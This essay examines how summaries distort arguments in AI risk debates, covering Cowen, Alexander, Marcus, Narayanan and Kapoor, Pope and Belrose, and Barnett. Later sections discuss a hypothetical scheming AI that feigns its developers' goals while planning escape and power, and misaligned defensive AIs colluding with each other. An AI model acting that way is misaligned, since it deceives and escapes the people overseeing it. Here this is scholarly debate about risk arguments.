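Cowen set out his view in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), an essay on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-founded.

1. For most of their lives, Americans have enjoyed physical safety under American dominance and have seen no radical technological change. AI is ending the technological calm, and conflict over Ukraine or Taiwan may end the safety.
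2. Nobody foresaw what fire, the printing press or fossil fuels would eventually do. The press brought upheaval along with the scientific revolution, but people would still choose to have it.
3. Nobody can foresee AI's long-term effects either. The right attitude is "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as unlikely. Extinction is "a distant possibility, just like every other future".
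4. Uncertainty is no reason to stand still, because the old stability is going to end anyway.
5. What matters, then, is what people get in return. AI could bring immense benefits, help with other existential risks and prolong America's lead. Waiting could mean a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem, and Cowen thought international cooperation was out of reach.
6. "So we should take the plunge."

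Cowen also supported research on alignment and had funded some of it.

Alexander answered in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He summarized the fallacy in two lines, that the situation is completely uncertain and "Therefore, it'll be fine", and presented Cowen's essay as an example. He quoted Cowen on the printing press and fire, then on extinction as a distant possibility, and then skipped to "So we should take the plunge." In Cowen's essay, the last two passages are separated by five paragraphs, which contain his claim that standing still is impossible and his argument about China.

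The two-line version therefore omits Cowen's reasons for going ahead despite the uncertainty. It also turns his advice into a forecast. Cowen did expect the good to outweigh the bad, but he also predicted a great deal of bad disruption. Like the engineer's advice in the flood, the omitted part of his argument doesn't require the risk to be small. If rivals will build dangerous AI whatever America does, an American pause might not reduce the risk even if it is 33%, as Alexander estimated. Alexander's refutation doesn't address this argument, so his two-line version is a straw man.

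Alexander wrote that he would normally try to answer the strongest form of an argument but couldn't work out what it was in this case. He suggested three possibilities, none of which involved rivals: that inventions have rarely threatened humanity, that extinction is only one outcome among many, and that an unproven danger counts as zero.

Alexander's answers do weaken Cowen's claim about distant possibilities, though. He imagines a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. The aliens might want to study people, convert them or buy uranium from them, and anyone could list dozens of such outcomes, with "the aliens kill all humans" as just one item. But the length of the list is no evidence of how likely each item is. Many different scenarios could also end in extinction, so extinction could be likely even if each scenario is unlikely. A commenter under *Response to Tyler Cowen's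 Existential risk* adds that engineers can predict that a certain reactor design might melt down even if they know little about the long-term effects of nuclear power.

Alexander also has a fair reply to the argument from history. Humanity has survived a hundred major inventions, which suggests a risk near zero. But by his count a smarter species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times, and the predecessor died out each time, which suggests a risk near 100%. Choosing one comparison over the other requires an argument, and Cowen hadn't given one.

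Alexander is less convincing when he says in Astral Codex Ten that total uncertainty should mean a probability of 50%. Ignorance is no better a reason for choosing 50% than for choosing zero. Someone who knows nothing about the aliens can't give a 50% chance each to the possibilities that they only want to trade, that they only want to study people and that they will kill everyone, because those chances add up to 150%.

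### Cowen's complaint

Cowen replied in Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023) that Alexander's post was "a gross misrepresentation of what I wrote", and listed what it left out. The table compares his list with both texts. Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty that nobody can put a probability on.

| What Cowen said Alexander ignored | Cowen's essay | Alexander's answer |
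|---|---|---|
| AI is coming anyway | A central premise | Only a joke about America's talent for strangling innovation |
| China | A central premise | Nothing |
| Long arguments about AI make people gloomy | Stated | Quoted but not answered |
| Historical reasoning | Stated at length | Quoted and partly answered |
| Hayek and Knightian uncertainty | A passing mention of Hayek, nothing on Knight | The mention of Hayek quoted |
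| Safety work needs more progress first | Nothing | Nothing |

Cowen was right that Alexander left out the two points that matter most, AI coming anyway and China. But Cowen also blamed him for ignoring points that weren't in the essay, which makes the original argument sound more complete than it was. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 270*, Alexander acknowledged that part of the dispute was about whether he had misunderstood Cowen, and linked to the original so readers could check.

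Cowen's wording also contributed to the misunderstanding. Alexander asked whether "distant possibility" meant 33%, 5–10% (the estimate he attributed to the median AI researcher), or 1%, and Cowen's essay doesn't specify a probability. Cowen's other remarks suggest he thought the risk was low. The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen* quotes him as saying he had "never been convinced" that AI would rise up and destroy the world. *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023) passes on an episode description that calls the risk "far from certain". Neither remark puts the risk at zero, and his argument about rivals doesn't depend on either.

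A short summary could have kept that argument. When the online magazine The Free Press reprinted the essay as *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), its editor explained in one sentence that AI, like fire and the printing press, "cannot and will not be stopped". That sentence leaves out extinction but includes the premise that Alexander missed.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on "speculative" risk

Narayanan and Kapoor give more detailed reasons than Cowen for thinking nobody can estimate the risk. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they argue that a forecaster needs either similar past events or a reliable model. Car insurers have records of similar drivers, and astronomers can use physics to extrapolate from small asteroid impacts to large ones. People forecasting extinction from AI have neither, so they rely on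 personal judgment. In a 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while the median forecasting expert put it at 0.38%.

Track records don't help much in judging forecasts of rare disasters. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never reports a probability below 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that this forecaster was worse. Someone could therefore exaggerate rare dangers enormously without anyone being able to tell from the scores.

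They suspect that the published estimates are too high, but add that "we just can't know for sure". On policy, they write that governments shouldn't "do nothing". They want measures that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They oppose restricting AI development, partly because they think a state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This objection doesn't depend on the risk being low.

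A reader objected in a comment under the essay that uncertainty also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's own argument. They had written that restrictions would probably *increase* existential risk, which is a confident claim about something they call unpredictable. The reader also asked whether policies should do good if the risk is high, not only if it is negligible. This addition is useful because the hospital program in the example above does good if the risk is negligible but does nothing to prevent the catastrophe.

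In their 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor called catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk. They meant that there is "epistemic uncertainty about whether or not the true risk is zero", which more research might resolve. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. They don't count nuclear war as speculative, because the uncertainty there is mostly about how events will unfold, which more observation is unlikely to resolve.

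The AI Futures Project took this as advice not to focus on speculative risks, and at first said that this was its own interpretation. But a few paragraphs later it criticized Narayanan and Kapoor's "dismissal" of such risks, which it said amounted to asking policymakers to "commit to ignoring black swans even harder". Black swans are events that people's models leave out.

"Ignoring" misstates what Narayanan and Kapoor asked for. At the start of the essay, they call for "reducing uncertainty as a first-rate policy goal" and for resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks. They define a speculative risk as one that research could resolve, so their own policy gives governments a reason to study it. The AI Futures Project quoted their recommendation of resilience in an appendix and elsewhere credited them with agreeing that policy should give existential risk "more-than-zero weight".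 "Deprioritize", the word in the project's list of their theses, is harsh but easier to defend than "ignoring", since they told policymakers to reject nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI out of most people's hands.

### Why nuclear war is a difficult example

The AI Futures Project argued more convincingly that the distinction between speculative and other risks doesn't hold. Nuclear war was supposed to be one of the non-speculative risks, but forecasters disagree about it too. On Metaculus, a quarter of estimates of the chance of nuclear war before 2050 were below 16% and another quarter were above 40%. Two groups of skilled forecasters once differed by a factor of ten on the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. A forecaster could start from a base rate of one nuclear conflict in about 80 years, but would have to abandon that figure if Vladimir Putin announced a launch on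 live television.

Disagreement alone doesn't refute the definition. Under it, a risk is speculative if it might really be zero, and hardly anyone thinks the risk of nuclear war might be zero while countries have nuclear weapons. The project's deeper objection is that someone with perfect foreknowledge would give both nuclear war and AI catastrophe probabilities of either 0% or 100%. It also objects that hidden facts could be decisive in both cases, such as whether Xi Jinping plans to invade Taiwan or whether future AI systems will behave like agents. The danger from AI also depends partly on choices that companies haven't made yet, so research can't settle it the way measurements settled the path of YR4.

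The category is also too broad. Narayanan and Kapoor treat the erosion of social trust by AI as a serious risk, but as the AI Futures Project pointed out, AI might improve trust instead. By Narayanan and Kapoor's definition, that risk should be speculative too. The project concluded that AI is harder to forecast than nuclear war, but only in degree. AI as Normal Technology had made almost the same point, describing the lack of comparable past events as "a matter of degree, not kind".

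The project argued that even a workable category would be dangerous to policymakers, and took its example from Cowen, who described two schools of thought about the new coronavirus on March 3, 2020. "Growthers" extrapolated from its rapid spread, while "base-raters" thought the worst outcomes unlikely because most of the world rarely changes quickly. Cowen didn't know which school was wiser, but said his concerns were rising. The project concluded that governments should have acted on their best guess without waiting for proof. That is a good answer to anyone who wants to wait for a reliable probability, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't, because one advantage of resilience is that governments can start building it without a forecast.

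### How much resilience could do

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Kapoor and Narayanan, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) defines resilience as the capacity "to withstand and adapt to harm". Against cyberattacks, Kapoor and Narayanan propose using AI to look for weaknesses in the systems of schools, hospitals and power grids, and paying experts who report flaws. Against biological attacks, they want better screening of synthetic biology orders. They accept that precautionary restrictions are sometimes warranted but say these need a stronger justification. Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, sum up society's readiness for catastrophic risks with "We have work to do but we're on track".

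Uncertainty can also be a reason to give governments more capacity to act. *Radical Optionality* starts from "profound uncertainty" about what transformative AI will be able to do and argues for building the institutions needed to govern it in a broad range of scenarios.

The proposals on cyberattacks and biological weapons mainly deal with people who misuse AI. They may do much less about misaligned AI, the risk that Narayanan and Kapoor called speculative. In its appendix, the AI Futures Project argues that defensive AI systems won't protect anyone if they are also misaligned, and imagines American and Chinese systems making a deal instead of defending their countries. In the worked example, the emergency program was better than the hospital program only because it cut the risk of catastrophe by a tenth. If it didn't cut that risk, it would save 50 fewer people than the hospital program.

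Narayanan and Kapoor recognized part of this problem. In a passage the AI Futures Project quotes, they wrote that fostering open-source AI would increase resilience but would also "risk unleashing out-of-control superintelligence". They chose resilience anyway, because they thought measures to contain a superintelligence would concentrate the market in fewer companies and so worsen the ordinary risks of AI.

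## Examples of failure treated as forecasts

Skeptics often support their arguments with examples of models failing at easy tasks. A skeptic might point out that a model can't count the trophies on a table, and a summary might then present this as a prediction that no such model ever will. When the next model counts them correctly, it seems to prove the skeptic wrong.

When a later model succeeds at a task that a skeptic showed an earlier one failing, the success refutes the prediction that models would keep failing, but it may not refute what the skeptic claimed. "This model makes silly mistakes" stays true however good later models are. "This way of building models has a limit that more data won't remove" is partly a claim about later models, so their successes can count against it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has made both kinds of claim, and in June 2022 he and Scott Alexander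 argued for a week about what he had said.

### Fifteen easy prompts

Marcus thinks language models need help from symbolic systems, which store facts explicitly and apply rules to them. In January 2020 he published a list of simple prompts that GPT-2 had completed absurdly. That August, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis did the same for its much larger successor in *GPT-3, Bloviator* (Marcus and Davis, 2020). They judged that far more data had helped only a little.

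Alexander typed fifteen of these prompts into a newer version of GPT-3 and published the results in *My Bet* (2022). The table gives eight of them.

| Prompt, shortened | Older model | Newer GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Two trophies on a table, plus another | GPT-2: five | Three |
| Four plates with one cookie on each | GPT-2: 24 | Four |
| Keys left in a pub before going home | GPT-2: on an old genie in England | In my purse |
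| Grew up in Hamburg, speaks fluent... | GPT-2: English | German |
| A little grape juice in your cranberry juice | GPT-3: you drink it and die | You sip it to check the taste |
| Table too wide for the doorway | GPT-3: saw the door in half | Take the legs off the table |
| Lawyer with a stained suit and a clean bathing suit | GPT-3: wears the bathing suit to court | Wears it, with excuses ready |
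| Clothes left at the dry cleaner's | GPT-3: "I have a lot of clothes" | At the dry cleaner's |

By Alexander's count, the newer model got right five to seven of the nine tasks GPT-2 had failed, and four and a half of the six the older GPT-3 had failed. He took this as an example of an AI "hype cycle", in which somebody, "usually Gary Marcus", finds trivial tasks that a new model fails and says they require true intelligence. In his account, a bigger model then does them, and the objectors move on to slightly harder tasks, which they say "mere clever pattern-matchers will never complete".

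In the passages Alexander quotes, Marcus does not predict that later models will fail the same prompts. Marcus had called GPT-2's failures "a clear sign that it is time to consider investing in different approaches", which is advice about research and a much weaker claim than saying the current approach will never work. Some people do hold the stronger view, such as a reader of Marcus's newsletter who commented that text alone, "no matter how much text", would never be enough.

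Alexander's argument doesn't depend on the exaggeration, because he drew a modest conclusion. He stressed that his results didn't show Marcus was wrong. He reasoned that someone could improve ELIZA, a crude early chatbot, without giving it real intelligence, and that the same might be true of GPT. In 2023 the LessWrong post *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reported that GPT-4 had answered all fifteen prompts correctly. The post reprints Alexander's description of the hype cycle in full but leaves out his caveat.

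### What Marcus said he had claimed

Marcus replied the next day in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*. He called Alexander's account of the cycle "not altogether inaccurate" in substance, and agreed that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to get any given example right. But he said his point had always been about the general kinds of mistake models made, not the specific prompts. He saw "zero qualitative change" in their mistakes about physical objects, social situations and the order of events. He offered to bet that he and Davis could find plenty of such failures in GPT-4 within a day of getting access. Alexander declined because he expected Marcus and Davis to succeed.

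Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, then reran their whole 2020 set, including the prompts GPT-3 had originally got right. GPT-3's success rate had risen only from 45% to 50%. When asked how many frogs are on a log after two of six leave and three more join, the model answered five, though it had correctly answered seven in 2020.

Their main criticism of Alexander's method is correct. He retested only failures, so he could detect improvement but not deterioration. Suppose a model answers at random and is right half the time. If someone retests only the questions it got wrong, it will get about half of those right, even though it hasn't changed.

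The full rerun is also inconclusive. With 157 tests in 2020 and 80 in 2022, a five-point difference could easily be chance, and a considerably larger real improvement could have gone undetected. Davis and Marcus also graded strictly, failing a sensible answer about eating soup without a spoon because it suggested asking for a fork if the restaurant had no spoons. They acknowledged, though, that the newer model was much less likely to say something ridiculous.

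Both sides also had to consider whether the models had seen the prompts before. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* raised this suspicion in March 2022, after a question that had once produced nonsense began to get the same sensible answer every time. Alexander had tried a similar example alongside each of the GPT-2 prompts, and a reader of the LessWrong post found that GPT-4 did just as well on a couple of reworded prompts. Another reader pointed out that the blog posts mostly reprint the wrong answers, so a model that copied them would not improve.

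### "Prove" and "provide evidence"

In a second essay, *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander wrote that, according to Marcus, GPT's failures "prove" that purely statistical AI is a dead end. Marcus called this a "strawman" in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, saying that he weighs evidence and would never claim to have proved anything.

Alexander changed "prove" to "provide evidence". *Gary Marcus*, an archive page of extracts from Alexander's blog, preserves his explanation that he had meant "prove" colloquially, for evidence so strong that someone asserts the conclusion without caveats. The word didn't fit even in that sense, because Marcus had written that GPT-2 "appears to be" counter-evidence and that it was time to "consider" other approaches.

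The correction was also incomplete, because the edited essay still has Marcus concluding that "nothing like this will ever be able to imitate the brain". In his reply, Marcus gave a 10% chance that AI could reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) without a paradigm shift (a basic change of approach). He was confident, but he didn't rule it out. His own wording made the misreading easier, since he answered a similar question with "no way" just before putting the odds at under 20%.

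Still, Alexander's counterargument works against the milder claim too. GPT-2 had about a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and GPT-3 had about a hundred billion. The human brain has the equivalent of a hundred trillion, by a guess that Alexander himself calls irresponsible. On those figures, GPT-2 was 100,000 times smaller than the brain and reasoned badly, while GPT-3 was 1,000 times smaller and reasoned noticeably better, so the failures are weak evidence about what a brain-sized system could do. Alexander also gave the prompts to a five-year-old, who scored 73% to GPT-3's 63%. If she has a model of the world, getting about a third of these questions wrong can't show that GPT-3 lacks one.

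Marcus had better evidence than the prompts. He cited BIG-bench, a large set of tests with 442 authors, which found that some abilities improved as models grew and others did not, and concluded that progress on the others would take new approaches. Unlike a list of one model's mistakes, a test of this kind addresses the disputed question of whether performance rises with size.

### The bet on pictures

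The bet in Alexander's title was with a reader called Vitor, not with Marcus. Alexander had predicted that a somewhat better language model would fix most of the silly mistakes made by DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator. Vitor thought the mistakes came from the lack of an internal model of the world. He said solving the problem seemed "AI-complete", meaning roughly as hard as building human-level AI, and he turned his example into a forecast himself by offering to bet on it.

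They chose five scenes that are easy to muddle:

- a stained glass library scene, in which a woman has a raven on her shoulder and the raven has a key in its mouth
- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- a digital picture of a desert, which a child is crossing on a llama with a bell on its tail
- a 3D image of an astronaut holding a fox that is wearing lipstick
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

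On June 1, 2025, the best available model would draw each of the five scenes ten times. Alexander would win if at least one picture was right in every detail for at least three of the scenes. In 2022 DALL-E 2 got none of the scenes right, though it came close with a farmer standing in front of the cathedral.

These terms test whether a model can sometimes draw such scenes, not whether it does so reliably. If a model gets each picture right only one time in ten, its chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Its chance of managing at least three of the five scenes, enough to win the bet, is then about 77%.

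Three months into the bet, Alexander claimed victory with pictures from Imagen, a Google model. Marcus disputed the claim and suggested that Google had fooled Alexander. Alexander denied that, but agreed that Marcus had made some useful points about how little five examples can establish. He said he had claimed only "some evidence" that ordinary progress would be enough. In 2025 he declared victory again, this time with GPT-4o, in a post called "Now I Really Won That AI Bet".

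Vitor's prediction failed, unless GPT-4o counts as human-level AI. The result is less damaging to Marcus. In April 2022 he had called compositionality, the way a phrase's meaning depends on its parts and how they fit together, "the wall". He complained that none of ten pictures of a red cube and a blue cube had matched the description, and the bet's result does answer that. He also complained that models handled such phrases unreliably, but the bet's terms were too lenient to test this.

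Alexander's 2025 post also repeats the old overstatement. He wrote that AI had so far managed everything people said it could "never" do without real understanding, and gave the example of Marcus declaring in 2020 that scaling "had failed". In fact, Marcus said the approach had failed "so far". Marcus called the 2025 post a straw man, mainly because he thought it didn't fully engage with the arguments about compositionality. Alexander replied that he had already covered all of Marcus's objections except one, that the model might have learned the published prompts, and that GPT-4o did equally well with new prompts of similar difficulty. This is a good answer about the pictures, but it doesn't correct the account of what Marcus said in 2020.

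### A bear and a sum

Bender and Koller also used GPT-2's mistakes to illustrate their argument about meaning. They gave GPT-2 the islander's plea for help against a bear and had it answer in place of the octopus. Bender was still showing its answers, including "You're not going to get away with this!", in November 2023, months after GPT-4 came out (Bender 2023, *ChatGPT in a Medical Setting*).

The slides don't predict that every later model will give useless advice about bears. A sensible answer from a newer model wouldn't refute the argument Bender makes there, because she says the listener supplies any sense in the octopus's messages. But if she would dismiss a good answer on those grounds, a bad one can't support her argument either, and can only help an audience picture it.

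Bender and Koller's other example is a real prediction, and it is accurate to report it as a failed forecast. In an appendix to their 2020 article, they asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals". After five attempts, they wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text. GPT-3, which was essentially a bigger GPT-2, came out that year, and OpenAI listed three-digit arithmetic among its new abilities.

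Bender gave another answer in the same slides to people who say that the predictions in "Stochastic Parrots" came true: "Those weren't predictions, they were warnings!" That fairly describes what the paper said about bias and misleading text, but it doesn't apply to the sum.

### What a success should count for

Marcus's defense is that the general weakness matters and the particular prompts don't. But if each new model solves the old examples, and skeptics pick new ones only after seeing what it gets wrong, it is unclear how anyone could find out that the weakness had gone. Alexander complained that Marcus agreed each generation of GPTs solved more reasoning problems but couldn't name any kind they would never solve. The LessWrong user who tested GPT-4 challenged Marcus to write prompts that it would fail and that GPT-5 would mostly still fail. One reader added that if a class of problems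 stays hard, somebody should be able to build a benchmark that models keep doing badly on.

Marcus made claims about more than current models. He wrote that large language models are on their own "inherently weak" at understanding the world, and he used the failures to argue for a different approach. Since he treated failures as evidence of an inherent limit, successes have to count against it.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that the method has a deep limit. They expect a model with the limit to fail a certain test 90% of the time, and a model without it to fail 50% of the time. If the model fails, the probability of a limit rises to (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5), or about 73%. If it passes, the probability falls to (0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5), or about 23%. One success changes the estimate more than one failure does here, because a model with the limit would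 rarely pass. But the success has to come from the same kind of system, on a question it hasn't memorized.

Skeptics have a partial answer. Another reader of the LessWrong post argued that nobody has a complete list of the abilities that make up human intelligence. Looking for new gaps is therefore a reasonable way to test the claim that a model is generally intelligent, even if the gaps are different each time. This argument is much less useful to a skeptic who says current methods can't produce AGI, because that skeptic has to show a gap that will last.

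### Predictions with dates

Marcus did make some claims that people can check. Alexander ended his second essay with five forecasts, and Marcus responded to each.

| Forecast | Alexander | Marcus | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A significantly better language model before 2030 | 97% | Agreed | True |
| One that makes few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning before 2030 | 66% | Wording too vague | Probably true |
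| The first AGI will descend from the deep learning behind GPT-3 | 90% | "Descendant" too loose | Open |
| It won't need a paradigm shift toward added symbolic systems | 66% | 20% | Open |
| It won't need any paradigm shift | 40% | 10% | Open |

Marcus accepted the last two as bets, but they have no deadline and depend on people agreeing that AGI exists. Their wording has also become harder to apply. He said it would be a paradigm shift if language models became one component of a larger system with a memory for storing and retrieving explicit statements. Today's AI agents write and run programs and keep notes in files. Marcus could call this the hybrid he wanted, while Alexander could call it deep learning with some tools attached.

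A similar problem affects Marcus's boldest promise, which was to post a video admitting he was wrong if "GPT-10" could watch whole films and answer subtle questions about the characters' motives, provided it was just a bigger GPT-3. Whatever the leading models can do with films, they don't meet that condition because they have had so much other training. Their success is weak evidence about what size alone can achieve. It is stronger evidence against the view, on which Marcus agreed with Yann LeCun in 2023, that GPT-4 was an "off-ramp" on the way to AGI. Models built on the same foundations now do long, skilled jobs and have settled famous problems in mathematics.

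An explicit forecast on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, has proved less accurate. *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]* predicted that bigger models wouldn't be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 wasn't. It also predicted that they would remain relatively weak at abstract reasoning and that "little will come of it".

Marcus also offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that AGI would not arrive by 2029, but Musk didn't reply. Marcus has a bet still open with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage about what AI will achieve by 2027. Its tests include a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize and a book worthy of a Pulitzer. Alexander thought these terms were too favorable to Marcus, given how often Marcus had called modern AI mostly hype. If AI made the discovery but couldn't quite write the book, Marcus could claim victory over the optimists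 even though AI had advanced faster than almost anyone expected.

Alexander had earlier described the opposite unfairness. If people predicted fifty huge advances in AI, Marcus doubted them all, and only one happened, Marcus would have been right forty-nine times. But Alexander expected everyone to remember the one Marcus got wrong.

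## Optimists' evidence on controllable AI, widened or narrowed in the retelling

Optimists argue from what models get right, rather than from their mistakes as Marcus and other skeptics do. By 2023 the best chatbots followed instructions fairly sensibly and mostly kept within moral limits. Several alignment researchers thought this was evidence against the prediction that advanced AI would almost certainly kill everyone.

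A summary can widen an optimist's argument about controlling AI, turning "current training methods work well" into "AI will be safe", or "a model can say what is right" into "a model will do what is right". It can also narrow the argument by treating a forecast about future AI as a remark about today's chatbots. In the best-documented dispute, between Matthew Barnett and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), each side says the other misread it.

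### Pope's objections to Yudkowsky

In early 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, said on the Bankless podcast that AI was nearly certain to end humanity. Quintin Pope, who studies how human values form and how AI might acquire similar ones, replied that March in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). Pope put the chance of doom at about 5%. He explained why he rejected Yudkowsky's arguments that nobody could align AI with current methods, but he didn't propose a new method for making AI safe.

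One of those arguments compares training an AI to evolution. Evolution shaped people to like honey and cooked gazelle, but when ice cream appeared they liked it even more. Yudkowsky infers that training an AI toward one goal can easily give it another. Pope answers that evolution shapes the genome, which sets up how a brain learns, whereas AI developers adjust the network itself. Each person acquires their own tastes during life, and people today like ice cream because eating it rewarded them. So the example compares two learners with different training, not one learner that behaves well in training and badly afterwards. Pope concludes, "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions".

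Out of context that sounds glib, but Pope added that he wasn't calling it easy, since developers often use learned reward systems that they don't fully understand. He also made exceptions to his claim that an alignment technique which works 99% of the time is close to a full solution, because users will look for ways to trick a finished model and a bad enough failure would itself create an intelligent adversary. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked Pope what would happen if somebody deliberately rewarded an AI for bad actions, and guessed that this was outside the scope of his argument. It probably is, because Pope's arguments concern developers who want an aligned AI.

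Pope's claim does cover future AI, though. He listed eleven ways researchers have tried to make AI learn better, including networks that edit themselves. Most didn't work very well, and he thought those that did were usually compatible with existing alignment methods. He expected future advances to follow the same pattern. A critic who asks whether today's methods would still work after a big advance is therefore responding to a claim Pope made.

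The clearest misreading in this exchange was Pope's own. Yudkowsky had said that current AI doesn't get smarter "as you run it", unlike people, who get smarter over their lives. Pope took him to mean that models don't improve during training, and pointed out that they do. Yudkowsky replied that Pope had "completely misunderstood", because he had meant that GPT-4 doesn't get smarter each time somebody uses it. Pope added the correction to his post and responded that developers could let a model keep learning during use, and that researchers who have built such systems haven't found that the systems need much less data.

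Pope was more careful with a remark about rockets. Yudkowsky had said that if you are wrong about something while building your first rocket, it would be surprising if the mistake made the rocket go twice as high on half the fuel. Pope wasn't sure whether the person who might be wrong was Yudkowsky or the optimists, so he said which reading he thought more likely and responded to both. He mostly agreed if Yudkowsky was talking about the optimists, but thought the remark made no sense if Yudkowsky was talking about himself, because a pessimist who discovers a mistake in his own arguments should usually become less pessimistic.

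Yudkowsky offered to respond to one point of Pope's choosing. Readers disagreed about whether this was dismissive and whether it was fair to criticize an unscripted podcast for a general audience. Declining to answer a long post is not the same as misstating it. According to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*, Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, gave Pope a $50,000 first prize that September. His winning essay argued against the premises of the "sharp left turn", a scenario in which AI suddenly becomes much more capable and departs from human values.

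### "AI is easy to control"

Later in 2023 Pope and Nora Belrose published an essay called "AI is easy to control". Byrnes (2023) wrote the first long response from the safety side, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. He reported in his opening sentence that they put the risk of human extinction from future AI at 1%, which they called "a tail risk worth considering". He didn't reduce their view to "AI is safe", though the title makes that an easy summary. He said he was much more pessimistic, praised the essay as substantive, and said his response wasn't a comprehensive rebuttal.

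Pope and Belrose argue, among other things, that AIs are "white boxes" because developers can read and change every number inside a network, which nobody can do with a brain. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, whose author had only skimmed their essay, replies that there is a "huge gap" between having these numbers and understanding them. That is true, but it answers only part of the argument. Training directly changes the numbers to produce the behavior that developers reward, whether or not anyone understands the result. Understanding matters more for checking whether a model that behaves well does so for the right reasons.

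Other replies were about scope. A commenter under Byrnes's post couldn't tell whether Pope and Belrose meant AI much smarter than any human, or language models "not much smarter than the smartest humans". The commenter was very optimistic about the language models but worried about the smarter AI. According to an automated summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* objects that success in controlling subhuman systems doesn't readily transfer to superhuman ones, and that a model can learn human values without adopting them as its goals.

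Pope and Belrose had themselves extended their claim about present methods to all future AI when they estimated the chance that it would cause extinction, so these replies did not widen the claim. Their critics are disputing the step from the evidence to the forecast, which is a legitimate objection.

The distinction between control and safety also matters for policy. One commenter who found the optimists persuasive accepted that people could still misuse an easily controlled AI. On that view, most proposals to pause AI would be hard to justify, but measures against misuse, such as requiring AI companies to check who their customers are, could become very important.

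### Counting arguments

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) disputes a narrower claim, an argument for expecting AIs to scheme. A scheming AI, as discussed in an earlier report by the safety researcher Joe Carlsmith, pretends to share its developers' goals while planning to escape and gain power. The argument is that a schemer could have almost any goal, while an honest AI needs a harmless one. *Counting arguments in AI safety* gives the general form, which is that if there are many more Xs than Ys, and no strong reason to expect a Y, then an X is much more likely.

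The argument depends on how likely training is to produce each goal, not just on how many goals would lead to scheming. Suppose 999 goals would lead to scheming and one wouldn't. If all 1,000 are equally likely, the chance of a schemer is 99.9%. But if training is 10,000 times as likely to produce the harmless goal as any one of the others, the chance is 999 / (10,000 + 999), or about 9%.

Belrose and Pope argue that similar reasoning has already failed. A large network could memorize its training data, or fit it in many other ways that would be useless on new data. Counting those ways would suggest that large networks can't learn general patterns, but they do.

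Three commenters replied to the essay without relying on a misstatement of it. Carlsmith welcomed the criticism and said there was much more to do "to clarify and maybe debunk" the theoretical arguments about scheming. Another agreed that the strict version of the argument was very weak, because it treats all goals as equally likely, and thought a looser version was still weak evidence. A third argued that networks avoid memorizing only because researchers spent years learning to prevent it, and that nobody yet knows how to prevent scheming.

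Someone else raised an objection that doesn't rely on counting goals. If developers press a "thumbs-up" button whenever a model makes people happy, then "make people happy" and "get the button pressed" earn the same reward in training, and it isn't obvious which goal the model would learn.

If summaries have widened Belrose and Pope's conclusion, that is partly because of their title. A reader pointed out that it mentions "AI doom" while the essay mostly discusses neural networks. The title is also broad because scheming is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, and the counting argument is only one reason to expect scheming. A writer who responds to the title is responding to a claim Belrose and Pope published, but not to the one they support best.

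### Barnett's claim about MIRI

GPT-4's common sense also led to a dispute about what MIRI had predicted. In an old essay by Yudkowsky, a person wants a genie to save their mother from a burning building, but only wishes for her to be farther from its center, so the genie throws her out. Some readers concluded that MIRI had expected AI to lack common sense and that GPT-4 had proved it wrong. MIRI's researchers replied that they had always worried about an AI that knows what people want but doesn't care.

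In Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), he agreed with MIRI that these readers had misunderstood it. But he thought MIRI's reply left something out, because there are three separate problems:

- Understanding: the AI knows what people value.
- Specification: people have a function they can consult that tells them how good or bad any outcome is.
- Caring: the AI acts to bring about the good outcomes.

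According to Barnett, MIRI never thought the problem was getting an AI to understand human values, but it did think that specifying those values and getting an AI to care about them would both be hard. Understanding isn't enough for specification, because an AI that knows what people value might lie about it or stay silent. GPT-4 made specification look easier, since people could ask it whether an outcome was good and usually get a reasonable answer. Barnett thought GPT-4 was probably on its way to judging outcomes about as well as an ordinary person.

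Barnett said he was not claiming that GPT-4 cares about human values. In the comments, he said he was uncertain how hard it would be to make an AI care about them. He also called his account of MIRI's current position a "very rough caricature" and offered to replace it with quotations if MIRI's staff thought it unfair.

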